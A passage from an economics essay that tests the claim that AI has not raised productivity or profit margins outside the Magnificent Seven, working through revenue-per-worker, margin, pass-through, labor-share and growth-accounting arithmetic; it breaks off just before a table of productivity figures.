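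Yotzov and colleagues cite some more positive studies of individual companies. Babina and co-authors link AI investment to new products and a higher company value. Eisfeldt and co-authors found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, companies whose employees do a lot of work that AI could affect gained about 5% in value relative to others. The short window makes better management an unlikely explanation for the gain, since investors already knew which companies were well run. But the gain reflects what investors expected in 2022, so it can't establish whether the profits have since arrived.

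*Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a March 2026 analysis of company earnings by the Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker. Of the management teams in the S&P 500, 70% discussed AI on their quarterly calls, but only 10% quantified its effect on a specific use and 1% its effect on earnings. When managers reported productivity gains on particular tasks, the median gain was about 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. Walker still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy.

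These findings are compatible. If customer support and programming make up a tenth of a company's work and become 30% more productive, the formula used for the bank gives an overall gain of about 2.4%, before subtracting any losses at later stages of the work. The 30% is probably too high an estimate for a typical company, because managers with disappointing results have little reason to announce them.

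A 2025 MIT study that is still cited found that only 5% of companies had seen a meaningful return from their generative AI pilot projects. Rogelberg calls the study "seminal and controversial". Companies run pilots to find out whether something works, so a high failure rate is normal. A count of pilots also misses employees who just use a chatbot in their daily work. The result depends, too, on how large a return has to be, and how soon it has to arrive, to count as meaningful. The models have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to how a project starting today will do.

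### Is business mostly judgment?

Slok has offered two explanations for the missing payoff. One is the doubt he raised in October, which Lichtenberg quotes: "in business, intelligence is mostly judgment."

There is some evidence for this. The finance chiefs found AI less helpful for high-stakes decisions that depend on the particular case, such as advice on mergers or tax strategy. He and his colleagues concluded that human attention and judgment become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Ford hired 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees, to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well. A Ford executive admitted that the company had given too little attention to what its most experienced engineers knew.

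But the finance chiefs also expected faster and more accurate decisions to be AI's largest benefit in 2026, at a little over 3%. And the software company in He's study handed much of its code review, a kind of judgment, to AI without having to undo a larger share of its changes.

The bigger problem is that Slok's explanation can account for a reduced payoff but not for zero payoff. If judgment makes up 70% of the work and AI can't help with it, halving the time for the other 30% would still let the company produce 18% more with the same staff, a gain that would be hard to miss. Slok could reply that the extra output is worthless without more judgment to go with it, since an executive who makes one big decision a month doesn't need ten reports on it. Demirer and colleagues found something similar in software, where most of the gain disappeared before release, but releases still rose by 30%.

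### Do regulation and old processes slow things down?

Slok's other explanation, from his June note, is that most companies outside tech must first rework their processes and data. He thought this could cause especially long delays in capital-intensive and heavily regulated sectors. His list of slow sectors includes health care, banking, insurance, energy, drugs, defense, manufacturing, transport, construction, education and law. These sectors make up a large part of the S&P 493.

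Regulation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since banks and insurers are heavily regulated and seem to be ahead. Among British firms, AI use is highest in finance and insurance and in professional and scientific work, according to Yotzov and colleagues. In the survey of American finance chiefs by Baslandze and colleagues, finance and high-skill services reported the largest gains in revenue per worker, and expected gains of more than 2% in 2026. The answers also implied that AI would eliminate roughly 500,000 jobs that year, about three quarters of them in those sectors. The British firms that expected the smallest productivity gains were in hospitality, construction and recreation, where much of the work is physical. How much of a job consists of text, numbers and code seems to matter more than how heavily it is regulated.

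Slok's own figures also fit the argument poorly. On 9 August, Slok reported that margins were stuck near 6% at makers and sellers of consumer staples and near 8% at other consumer companies, most of which face lighter regulation than a bank or a hospital. Health care margins had halved since 2015, but most of that period came before ChatGPT, so slow adoption of AI can't be the main cause.

The evidence is stronger for Slok's point about old processes and data. Finance chiefs named privacy, untrained staff and doubts about the technology among their main reasons for not investing in AI. At the software company, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. The company sold software, encouraged AI use and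 put no limit on token spending, so a bank whose payment system dates from the 1980s would probably find it harder to raise output with AI.

The early gains in finance may have come from easier tasks, such as drafting documents and writing new code, while decisions about loans and claims have changed little. In that case, banks could be ahead of other sectors today and still face the years of slow redesign that Slok expects. Sector-wide averages can't show whether this is happening, because they combine both kinds of work.

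## Revenue per worker: how the measure works and what it shows

Revenue per worker uses only the sales and employee numbers that companies publish, whereas surveys rely on executives' guesses about how much AI has helped. But the measure can fail to show a real gain, and it can rise when nobody has become more productive.

### Apollo's chart

Apollo adjusts revenue per worker to the prices of the fourth quarter of 2019:

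real revenue per worker = sales / (price level × number of employees)

The price level is 1 at the end of 2019. If prices have risen by 30% since then, a company that now sells $650,000 per worker appears on the chart at $500,000. A flat line means sales per worker have kept up with inflation.

On Apollo's October chart, revenue per worker at the Magnificent Seven rose about 45%, from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026. At the S&P 493, it has stayed near $550,000 since 2019.

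An earlier version of the chart, published on 8 June in Apollo's *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down* (2026), looks quite different. It compared the seven with small companies. Duprey (2026), in *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, reports that revenue per employee had risen 20% since 2023 at the seven, to $270,000, and fallen 14%, to $122,000, in the Russell 2000, an index of about 2,000 smaller US companies.

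The June figure of $270,000 and the October figure of $800,000 for the seven can't be on the same measure. The June figure probably covers a single quarter. Four such quarters make $1.08 million, and adjusting for 30% inflation leaves about $830,000, close to the October figure. The change of comparison group matters more for Slok's argument. Revenue per worker was falling at the small companies used in June but flat at the large companies in the October chart.

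Employee numbers are also less up to date than sales, because most US companies report sales every quarter but headcount only once a year. A fast-growing company's latest sales may therefore be divided by last year's headcount. Apollo smoothed the June data with a 60-day moving average, but this doesn't make the employee numbers more current.

The 0.6% gain implied by the finance chiefs' answers for 2025 would add $3,300 to the S&P 493's figure, too little to see on a chart that extends to $800,000. A 10% gain would add $55,000 and be easy to see, unless something else had lowered the figure by as much.

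### How a price cut can hide a gain

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 workers and sells 5.5 million units a year at $100 each. AI then lets 950 workers do the same work, and competition forces the company to cut its price by 5%.

| | Before AI | With AI, same price | With AI, price cut 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Units sold | 5.5 million | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |
| Price | $100 | $100 | $95 |
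| Sales | $550 million | $550 million | $522.5 million |
| Units per worker | 5,500 | 5,789 | 5,789 |
| Revenue per worker | $550,000 | $578,947 | $550,000 |

Each worker now produces 5.3% more, but revenue per worker is back where it started. Customers have received the gain as lower prices.

Whether revenue per worker shows the gain after an inflation adjustment depends on which price index the economist uses. With an index for the manufacturer's own industry, where prices have fallen 5%, the adjusted figure is $578,947, which shows the gain. A general index also covers rent, food and everything else, so one industry's price cut barely changes it and the gain stays hidden. Using a general index can also make the figure too high. When oil prices rise faster than other prices, a refiner's adjusted revenue per worker goes up even if it sells no more barrels.

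But a 5% cut in staff is unlikely to lower the price by 5%. If each worker costs the manufacturer $100,000 a year, cutting 50 of them saves $5 million, or 0.9% of sales. Passing all of it on to customers would lower the price to about $99.09 and leave revenue per worker at roughly $573,700, still 4.3% higher than before. To cut the price by the full 5%, the company would need other savings, perhaps from suppliers that also use AI and have cut their own prices. If companies everywhere did this, general inflation would fall too, and the inflation adjustment would restore some of the gain.

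Price cuts could therefore hide part of a gain across the S&P 493, but probably not most of a large one.

### How the figure can rise without any gain

*Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the example of a company with $10 million in sales and 100 employees, or $100,000 each. If the company cuts its staff to 80 and sales stay the same, the figure rises to $125,000. The 20 people may have been unnecessary, or the other 80 may be working longer hours, which a count of employees doesn't capture. The company may also have moved the work to a contractor, whose staff aren't included in the count.

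Replacing employees with AI affects revenue per worker in the same way as replacing them with a contractor. The employee count falls, and the measure doesn't include the fee the company pays instead. Ricoh's claims division would look better on this measure, even though its new process cost far more than doing the work by hand.

Mergers can raise or lower revenue per worker. Suppose the manufacturer in the table, before it adopts AI, buys a parts supplier with 400 workers that sold only to the manufacturer. The manufacturer gains 400 workers but no revenue, because the supplier's sales are now internal transfers. Revenue per worker drops from $550,000 to about $393,000, even though nobody works differently. Buying a wholesaler that sells a great deal with few staff would raise the figure.

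These problems do little to weaken Slok's conclusion. Layoffs and outsourcing raise revenue per worker, so if the S&P 493 companies did a lot of either, their flat revenue per worker would overstate their performance.

### Why the Magnificent Seven pulled ahead

Part of the gap on Apollo's chart comes from the year the rise begins. The seven companies employed about 1.3 million people in 2019 and nearly 2.4 million in 2022, according to their annual reports. Amazon alone added more than 700,000, largely in warehouses and delivery, where sales per worker are far lower than at a software company. The seven companies' combined sales per worker fell from about $720,000 in 2019 to about $600,000 in 2022, after adjusting for inflation.

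The 2022 figure is close to Apollo's $550,000, which suggests that Apollo calculates it in a similar way. If so, the seven companies' revenue per worker is now only about 11% above its 2019 level, and most of the rise since 2022 made up for an earlier fall. They have still done better than the S&P 493 since 2019, but by much less than 45%.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Nine Charts on the AI Boom*, attributes the rise in revenue per worker at the largest tech companies to both layoffs and AI use. Layoffs can't directly explain much of it. The seven companies' latest annual reports show a total of about 2.4 million employees, roughly the same as in 2022, so nearly all of the increase came from higher sales. Layoffs did help keep headcount from growing, since the companies were also hiring.

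The extra sales came partly from selling AI to other companies. Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI developers use, increased its annual sales from $27 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $216 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia employs fewer than 50,000 of the seven companies' 2.4 million workers, but its sales growth, adjusted for inflation, added about $60,000 to revenue per worker across the group, or roughly a quarter of the rise on Apollo's chart.

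Some of Nvidia's biggest customers are also in the group. When Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips for a data center, the purchase adds to the group's sales because it raises Nvidia's sales without reducing Microsoft's. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet then rent out computing power to AI developers and other companies, which adds to the group's sales again.

The seven also use AI themselves. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and better AI can help them choose which ads people see. Slok is looking for this sort of gain at other companies. But online advertising was growing quickly long before ChatGPT, and total sales don't show how much AI has added.

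The seven are therefore a poor guide to what AI could do elsewhere. A hospital group can use AI to write its letters, but it doesn't have $216 billion in chip sales. Kedrosky, who also finds the S&P 493 essentially flat since 2019, concludes that the AI productivity boom remains concentrated in the companies that sell the technology. The sales figures support his view of which companies are gaining, but they don't establish a productivity boom, because Nvidia's revenue per worker would have risen sharply even if its own engineers had never used AI.

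The Magnificent Seven also compare well with the rest of the 500 companies partly because they were picked after they had succeeded. Investors started using the name in 2023, when the companies' shares were already leading the market. This selection affects the early part of the rise more than the later part, because nobody in 2023 could choose companies by the sales they would report in 2026.

### The S&P 493 is not "outside tech"

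Other companies in the S&P 493 besides Broadcom and Oracle also profit from the AI boom. They include AMD and Micron, which make or design chips for AI; the software company Palantir; and makers of the electrical equipment that data centers need.

Cybersecurity companies have benefited too, because AI makes attacks cheaper and their customers need more protection. By late October, according to Kedrosky, cybersecurity shares had risen 61% in 2026, compared with 8% for the Magnificent Seven. Several of the largest cybersecurity companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, belong to the S&P 493. Share prices reflect investors' expectations and don't measure sales, but the rise shows that investors see winners from AI well beyond the seven.

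Calling this group "outside of tech" is wrong, but excluding these companies would make Slok's case stronger. If revenue per worker in the S&P 493 is flat even with them included, it must have fallen slightly at the others. Suppose companies that sell AI or equipment for it employ 5% of the group's workers, started at the group's average of $550,000 per worker and have since gained 40%. For the group's average to stay flat, revenue per worker at the remaining companies must have fallen by about 2%.

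Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains in national productivity since 2022. If the S&P 493 has a similar pattern, its flat line for revenue per worker combines gains in a few industries with declines in others. Separate lines for sellers of AI, heavy users and all other companies would test Slok's claim much better than one line for all 493.

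### A New York Fed study that found growth

Nine days before Slok's note, Jeremy Pearce, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, published an analysis titled "Revenue per Worker Is Up". Pearce studied listed US companies in manufacturing and services, leaving out finance, real estate and some other hard-to-measure sectors. According to Nordqvist, real revenue per worker at these companies grew by 0.7% a year from 2010 to 2019 and by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025.

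At 2.2% annual growth, revenue per worker that started at $550,000 would reach about $627,000 after six years, a rise of about 14%. That is hard to reconcile with flat revenue per worker at the S&P 493.

The obvious explanation is that Pearce's sample presumably includes the Magnificent Seven. To see how much difference they could make, suppose that both groups started at $550,000 in 2019, and that the seven then rose to $800,000 while everyone else stayed flat. If w is the seven's share of all workers, the combined figure at the end is:

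$550,000 + w × $250,000

The seven employ about 2.4 million of the roughly 28 million people who work for S&P 500 companies, or 9%. With that share, the combined figure is $572,500, up 4.1% over six years, or about 0.7% a year, and the seven would account for a little under a third of the growth that Pearce found. For the combined figure to reach $627,000, they would have to employ about 31% of the workers.

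Even this overstates the seven's gain in revenue per worker, because they started well above $550,000 in 2019 and the $800,000 figure is from 2026, a year after Pearce's data end. The total of 28 million is approximate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than three to change the answer.

Weighting by sales could increase the seven's contribution. Pearce weights profit margins this way, so a company with twice the sales counts twice as much. If Pearce weighted revenue per worker the same way, the seven would count for more than their share of employees, and the combined rise would be about 5.7%, which is still only two fifths of the total.

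In the version without sales weights, the other companies would need growth of about 1.7% a year to make up the difference, which is far from flat. That is more than twice the growth rate for Pearce's whole sample in the 2010s.

Some of the disagreement may come from how sales were adjusted for inflation. Pearce adjusted each company's sales for price changes in its industry, whereas Apollo's chart may use a single measure of inflation for all companies. In that case, price cuts like the manufacturer's would count as growth in Pearce's figures but not in Apollo's. This difference is unlikely to explain the entire remaining gap. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, and prices at the other companies would have to have risen by only about 13% to account for it. That is believable for computers and some manufactured goods, but not for restaurants or groceries.

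The choice of companies must matter too. The S&P 493 includes banks and insurers, whose revenue depends heavily on interest rates and financial markets. Pearce left them out. Pearce's sample also extends beyond the S&P 500, so it should contain many smaller companies. If revenue per employee has been falling at small companies, as Apollo's June chart indicates, including them would lower Pearce's growth rate and make the disagreement with Slok harder to explain.

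Pearce's result is a good reason to doubt that the S&P 493 has been flat, but it is weak evidence that AI has paid off. The faster growth is an average over six years, and ChatGPT appeared almost halfway through, in November 2022. The same years included the pandemic and a burst of inflation, either of which could have changed sales per worker more than AI did. To credit AI, an economist would need to show that growth sped up again after 2022, and that it sped up most at the companies that used AI most.

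## Profit margins and who keeps the gains from AI

Even when AI raises output per worker, a company's shareholders may gain nothing, because the benefit can go to customers through lower prices, to workers through higher pay, or to AI providers through fees. The profit margin, Slok's other main measure, reflects only what the company keeps, so it is a harder test for AI than revenue per worker.

### Slok's margin figures

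According to data Slok published in the summer, profit margins at the Magnificent Seven rose from around 15% in the first quarter of 2023 to 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Rogelberg reports that margins at the S&P 493 stayed around 10% over the same three years.

In August Slok broke profit margins down by sector. He found that health care margins had halved since 2015, consumer companies' margins had stayed flat at 6% to 8%, and energy and materials companies had lost most of the gains they made in 2022 and 2023. Margins had improved in a few sectors, but Slok thought those gains looked like an ordinary business recovery.

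Slok has a point that higher profit margins outside Big Tech are not necessarily a payoff from AI. Industrial companies' margins rose from 10.7% to 12.5% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet. But two large gains unrelated to AI lifted that quarter's profits. FactSet noted that Boeing booked a $9.6 billion gain from selling a business and that the turbine maker GE Vernova had a $2.9 billion tax benefit.

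The health care figure is harder to interpret. A sector's margin is its total profit divided by its total sales, so companies with large sales affect it most. Suppose drugmakers sell $100 billion a year at a 20% margin and drug wholesalers sell $100 billion at 2%. The sector's margin is 11%. If the wholesalers' sales triple, it drops to 6.5%, even though no company's margin has changed. Insurers and wholesalers have thin margins and have grown much larger since 2015, and their growth probably explains part of the fall.

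### Why other sources report higher margins

A gross margin subtracts only the direct cost of what a company sells. An operating margin also subtracts overheads such as head-office salaries, and a net margin subtracts interest and tax as well. Net margins also include investment gains, which can be very large.

The S&P 500's net profit margin was 14.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 16.9% in the second, according to FactSet data in First Trust's *Factoid* (2026). The second figure includes paper gains on investments at two companies, and without them it was 15.0%. *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* (Dhillon, 2026) reports that the data provider LSEG also calculated a margin of nearly 15.0%, a record. For the third quarter, FactSet reported the second-highest margin in more than 15 years, which would put it between 14.8% and 16.9%.

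These figures cover all 500 companies, but they are too high to be consistent with Slok's. Apollo's revenue chart implies that the seven make about 12% of the index's sales. If margins were 25% at the seven and 10% elsewhere, the index's margin would be 11.8%. To reach FactSet's 14.8% with the S&P 493 at 10%, the seven would need a margin of 50%.

The difference probably comes from what counts as profit. FactSet uses the version of earnings that most analysts use, which for many companies is an adjusted figure that leaves out items such as restructuring costs. Slok's figures, which come from Bloomberg and Macrobond, would be lower if they follow official accounting rules (GAAP) or average several quarters at a time of rising profits.

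Slok's figures are also best read as approximate. According to Rogelberg, the profit margin of the Bloomberg 500, an index of large US companies that includes the seven, stayed at 12%. If so, and if the seven's margin rose from 15% to 25%, the margin at the other companies must have fallen from about 11.6% to 10.2%. "Around 10%" could therefore hide a change of a percentage point or more.

How analysts treat investment gains matters most for the Magnificent Seven. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported a net gain of $98.0 billion, mostly on shares it owned, and Amazon reported $53.4 billion, mostly on its stake in Anthropic, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). Analysts counted both gains as earnings. For Nvidia, they used a figure that excluded investment gains, according to a later edition.

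Slok's data for the seven stop one quarter earlier, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reported significant one-off gains in that quarter too. Part of the rise to 25% may therefore reflect the higher value of their stakes in AI developers. Operating margin excludes those gains, so it would better measure whether selling AI is profitable.

### Profits outside the seven grew quickly in 2026

FactSet's earnings growth figures do separate the two groups, and they fit poorly with a flat margin. In the third quarter of 2026, profits rose 34.7% from a year earlier at the S&P 493 and 27.0% at the seven, according to Fan's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *从Mag7到Lag7* ("From Mag 7 to Lag 7"). Profits at the 493 had last grown faster than at the seven in late 2022, when the seven's profits fell by 30.6%.

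The effect on the margin depends on how fast sales grew:

new margin = old margin × (1 + profit growth) / (1 + sales growth)

For a 10% margin to stay at 10%, sales would also have to grow by 34.7%. A year earlier, sales across the whole index were growing by about 7%, according to Breakingviews' *Humble 493 hang tough with the Magnificent 7*. If the S&P 493's sales grew by 10% in the third quarter of 2026, a 10% margin would have risen to 12.2%. With 15% growth, it would have risen to 11.7%.

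Most of these results came out after Slok's October note, but the trend was already visible. FactSet's August figures showed that the S&P 493's profits had grown by 31.8% in the second quarter. Days before the note, FactSet expected third-quarter growth of 27.7%, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500's Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026). Slok's description of profits as "flat" was probably out of date when he wrote it, unless his measure averages several quarters, which would delay the rise.

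That doesn't mean AI has started to pay off for the companies that use it. One of the biggest contributors was Micron, a memory chip maker in the S&P 493. Its earnings rose more than tenfold in its latest quarter because AI data centers need so much memory, according to MarketWatch's *These surprising stocks could be some of the biggest drivers* (2026). LSEG attributed 5.79 percentage points of the whole index's expected earnings growth to Micron, according to EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026). The S&P 493 earned roughly three quarters of the index's profits a year earlier, so Micron alone added about 7 or 8 points to the group's growth.

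Old losses helped too. In the third quarter of 2025 Boeing took a $4.9 billion charge for delays to its 777X jet, and the satellite company EchoStar also had heavy charges. Both only had to avoid repeating them to look much better in 2026. (The seven had the opposite problem. Alphabet's investments lost nearly $9 billion in value and Meta took a $10 billion legal charge, according to Laidley (2026), in *Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You're Big Tech*.)

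Without Micron, profits at the rest of the S&P 493 still grew by roughly 27%. Some of that growth came from other AI suppliers, some from recovering companies like Boeing, and some could have come from AI making companies more efficient. The totals don't show how much came from each. Fan reports that Bank of America now also tracks an "AI Big 10", which adds Broadcom, AMD and Micron to the Magnificent Seven. Excluding all ten instead of just the seven would help separate AI suppliers' profits from those of other companies.

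### How large a gain has to be to show

Suppose labor costs are 20% of sales, and a third of companies use AI to cut theirs by 5%. The group's margin rises by:

0.20 × 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.0033

That is about 0.3 percentage points, which would take a margin of 10% to 10.3%. After tax at 21%, the net margin would rise by less than 0.3 points. At a company with sales of $400,000 per employee, the saving is $4,000 per employee. If AI costs $100 per employee, it barely reduces that saving, but if it costs $2,000, it halves it.

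A 5% cut in labor costs is also an optimistic assumption, given what companies report so far. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues estimated that AI raised sales per employee by 0.29% over three years. If that gain reduced labor costs by the same percentage, it would add about 0.06 percentage points to the margin. The 1.8% gain that American finance chiefs expected for 2026 would add about 0.36 points.

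*S&P 500 Reporting Net Profit Margin Of At Least 12%* (Butters, 2024) shows that FactSet's net profit margin for the S&P 500 fell from 12.2% to 12.0% between two quiet quarters in 2024. A gain of 0.3 points is only slightly larger than that 0.2-point change, and much smaller than a 1.4-point revision during one earnings season in 2026. *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years* (Butters, 2026) put the first-quarter margin at 13.4% in late April, and it was 14.8% once the remaining companies had reported.

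Profit margins in individual sectors are even noisier. Utilities' margins rose from 12.8% to 16.7% in one quarter of 2025, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025). A sector's gain from AI would have to be several percentage points, or last for years, to be detectable in figures like these.

A careful reader of Slok's chart might notice a rise of one percentage point in the group's margin. A rise that large would require every company to save 5% of its labor costs, or a third of them to save 15%. The surveys show no sign of savings on that scale yet.

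Tariffs, energy and interest costs can all move margins by at least as much:

- A retailer whose imports cost 10% of its sales loses a point of margin if a new 10% tariff applies to them and it doesn't raise prices.
- An airline that spends a quarter of its sales on fuel loses five points when fuel costs rise by 20%. Oil producers gain from the same rise: the energy sector's earnings were up 128.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FactSet.
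- A company with debts worth half its annual sales loses a point before tax when it refinances them at 5% instead of 3%.

All three affected companies between 2023 and 2026 and could easily have masked a small gain from AI. Breakingviews made a similar argument in November 2025, when margins outside the financial sector reached a record of about 13% despite tariffs and inflation. It took this as a sign of "genuine strides in efficiency" at both the seven and the 493. But inflation can also raise margins without any gain in efficiency, if companies raise prices faster than their costs rise.

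These costs could hide a two-point gain from AI only if they lowered margins by two points more than factors other than AI raised them. Comparing companies in the same industry would avoid much of this problem, since two airlines, for example, pay similar prices for fuel. If the airline that used more AI also improved its margin more, that would be much better evidence of AI's effect than the average for 493 companies.

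### Customers and AI suppliers

A company that saves money with AI keeps the savings as profit only until someone else can claim them. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a cost saving that customers receive through lower prices.

Take a company that sells a product for $100 and spends $90 to make it. AI saves it $4.

| | Price | Cost | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $90 | $10 | 10.0% |
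| The company saves, its rivals don't | $100 | $86 | $14 | 14.0% |
| Rivals save too, and half goes to customers | $98 | $86 | $12 | 12.2% |
| Rivals save too, and all of it goes to customers | $96 | $86 | $10 | 10.4% |
| The price falls until the margin is 10% again | $95.56 | $86 | $9.56 | 10.0% |

In the last row, AI cuts the cost of production by more than 4%, but the margin does not change because customers receive slightly more than the whole saving. With pass-through of exactly 100%, the margin would rise a little, because the same $10 of profit would be a larger share of a lower price.

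The table also shows why a company might keep paying for AI that never raises its margin. If its rivals have cut their price to $95.56 and it still spends $90 per unit, its profit falls to $5.56, a margin of 5.8%. Buying AI would add $4 of profit per unit but only bring the margin back to 10%. This is a problem for Slok's explanation of why companies cut their token bills. A finance chief who looked only at the margin might conclude that AI had achieved nothing, even though cancelling it would lose the company $4 per unit.

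However, it's doubtful that customers have already received most of the savings. Competition pushes prices down mainly when each extra unit becomes cheaper to produce. Much of the AI spending so far has gone on programming and office work, which are often overheads. A manufacturer that spends less on its legal department has no immediate reason to cut its prices, and its rivals may not have made the same savings yet. Companies keep more of their savings in markets with little competition. In the textbook case of a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve, the price falls by half of any saving in unit costs. So some of the early gains should have shown up in profit margins, if they were large enough to see.

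At the end of August, Slok wrote that AI's success would bring technology companies trillions of dollars in revenue and push prices down across the economy, according to Dong's *AI成功带来通缩、AI失败转向安全* ("AI success brings deflation, AI failure a flight to safety"). This is in tension with his June argument that AI companies' value depends on higher margins at the S&P 493. If competition leads companies to pass their savings on to customers, AI could succeed while those margins stay flat.

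AI suppliers can also take part of the saving by charging more. In the example of a company that saves $4,000 per employee, an AI bill of $100 per employee gives the supplier only 2.5% of the gain. Slok argued in February that competition would keep prices low for users, and the fall in token prices since then supports him. Customers may also be resisting higher bills. On the day of Slok's note, *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) quoted an economist who thought the slow payoff implied "a growing reluctance to pay for AI services".

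Suppliers of scarce products are doing much better. Memory chips are in such short supply that Micron can charge very high prices, and analysts expected Nvidia's net income for its latest quarter to approach $60 billion. A bank that uses AI contributes a small part of this money through its token bill, but most of it currently comes from companies building data centers in the hope that customers will pay for them later.

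### Workers and the falling labor share

Workers could keep some of the gain if AI made them more valuable and employers had to pay more to hire or keep them. They could also use the time saved to have an easier day, which wouldn't show up in company accounts. But the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers in wages and benefits, has been falling, which suggests that higher pay isn't absorbing most of the gains from AI across the economy.

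Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026), in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, found that it was at its lowest level since the Second World War. The article appeared on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, and put the share 1.6 percentage points below its level before the pandemic. The share is:

labor share = (hourly pay × hours) / (price of output × amount of output)

Labor's share of income falls when output per hour grows faster than hourly pay after inflation. If productivity grows by 2.5% in a year and real pay by 1.5%, a labor share of 55% drops to about 54.5%. Workers are better off, but they have received less than the full gain.

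In November, a Boston Fed paper by Garga and Olivei (2026), *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, tested two explanations for the recent fall in the labor share. One was that companies had gained market power, meaning they could charge more above their costs, and the other was technological change. Garga and Olivei found that technology had played some role across industries, but found only limited evidence of a rise in market power on its own.

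They did not rule out that technology itself had increased some companies' market power. In the table above, the company whose rivals haven't adopted AI can keep its price at $100 and raise its margin to 14%. Its market power has grown only because its technology is better, and it loses that advantage once its rivals catch up.

The labor share fell in a wide range of industries, which counts against the view that only Big Tech's owners have gained since the pandemic. But the fall is small on the scale of Slok's chart. If labor costs are 20% of a company's sales and 55% of the income it generates, then shifting 1.6 percentage points of that income from pay to profit would raise its margin by about 0.6 points. The actual rise would probably be smaller, because some of the money would go to interest or to replacing worn-out equipment.

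The paper is also weak evidence about AI in particular. The labor share began to fall after the pandemic arrived in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and "technological change" also includes warehouse robots and better software. Part of the longer decline may not be real. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, describes research that attributes about a third of it to owners of businesses such as medical and law practices, who now take more of their earnings as profit instead of salary, so less of their income counts as pay even though they do the same work.

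### Gains for users and new businesses

Some benefits of AI never appear in a large company's accounts. In June 2025, on the same day he answered Slok's prediction of higher productivity, DeLong published *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*. He expected AI to have "a minimal impact on measured GDP" in the short and medium run, but a limited positive effect on people's welfare. He compared AI to Excel and said people would benefit only if they controlled how they used it, so that others couldn't use it to capture their attention.

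GDP and welfare can differ because GDP counts what people pay but not how much more they would have been willing to pay. Economists call this difference consumer surplus, and one way to measure it is to ask people how much money they would want for giving up a service for a month. Suppose a student would want $50 to give up a free chatbot. The student's gain is $600 a year, none of which appears in GDP or in anyone's profit margin. If 100 million people valued AI as highly, their gain would be $60 billion a year. That would be substantial but only around 0.2% of US GDP, which is compatible with DeLong's word "limited". His forecast is well over a year old, though, and the models have improved a lot since then, so the value to users has probably grown.

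New businesses can also gain while the S&P 493 gains nothing. If two accountants use AI to set up on their own and win clients from a large firm, the accountants earn more and the clients may pay less, but the large firm's profits fall. Slok's measures would record only the large firm's lower profits, and only if the firm was in the index. He might agree, since he wrote in November that AI makes it much easier to start a business.

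Investors in AI companies would benefit from some of these outcomes but not others. The student's $600 doesn't benefit them unless the AI provider can sell advertising or start charging. An easier working day benefits employees, but their employer has little reason to pay for it. If competition forces companies to lower their prices, they would still need to buy AI to keep up with their rivals, and an AI provider with few competitors could profit from that. With many competitors, the price of AI would fall toward the cost of running it. Customers would then keep nearly all the benefit, and the people who paid for the data centers might not get their money back.

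## What national productivity statistics show about AI

When competition forces companies to pass their savings from AI on to customers, profit margins may not change, but national productivity should still rise. Statisticians adjust output for price changes, so a company that makes the same goods in fewer hours counts as more productive whether the gain goes to customers, workers or shareholders. National statistics should therefore include gains that Slok's company data would miss. Slok found no such gains in the national statistics either, writing that "there are still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026).

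Slok's chart showed total factor productivity (TFP), which has been weak. Labor productivity, the more familiar measure, has been growing much faster than in the 2010s.

### Growth accounting

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much of a rise in output came from more labor and how much from more capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The standard formula is:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labor share × labor growth) + TFP growth

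The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. TFP growth is whatever the first two terms leave over, so it includes better technology and better management, but also every measurement error. Subtracting the growth in hours from both sides gives:

labor productivity growth = (capital share × growth in capital per hour) + TFP growth

This version leaves out changes in workers' skills, which the official statistics include. Suppose capital's share is 40%, roughly the recent American figure. If businesses add 5% to their capital in a year and hours stay the same, output per hour rises by 2% even if TFP doesn't rise.

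A new data center could have this effect. Say it costs $10 billion, employs 200 people and sells $2.5 billion of computing a year after paying for electricity. That is $12.5 million per employee, so it raises the national average. But chips lose value quickly and investors want a return, so the capital might also cost about $2.5 billion a year. Output rises only because the country has put in more capital. TFP would rise if the data center, or the companies that rent it, produced more than the capital cost.

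### The measure Slok chose

Slok used the San Francisco Fed's utilization-adjusted productivity series, which subtracts an estimate of how much harder businesses are working their people and equipment. Without this adjustment, a bakery that ran its ovens for 16 hours a day instead of eight would seem to have better technology. Nobody can observe effort across a whole economy, so economists infer it mainly from changes in hours per worker.

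The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August, gives these annualized growth rates for American businesses. The last column is the average of the four quarters.

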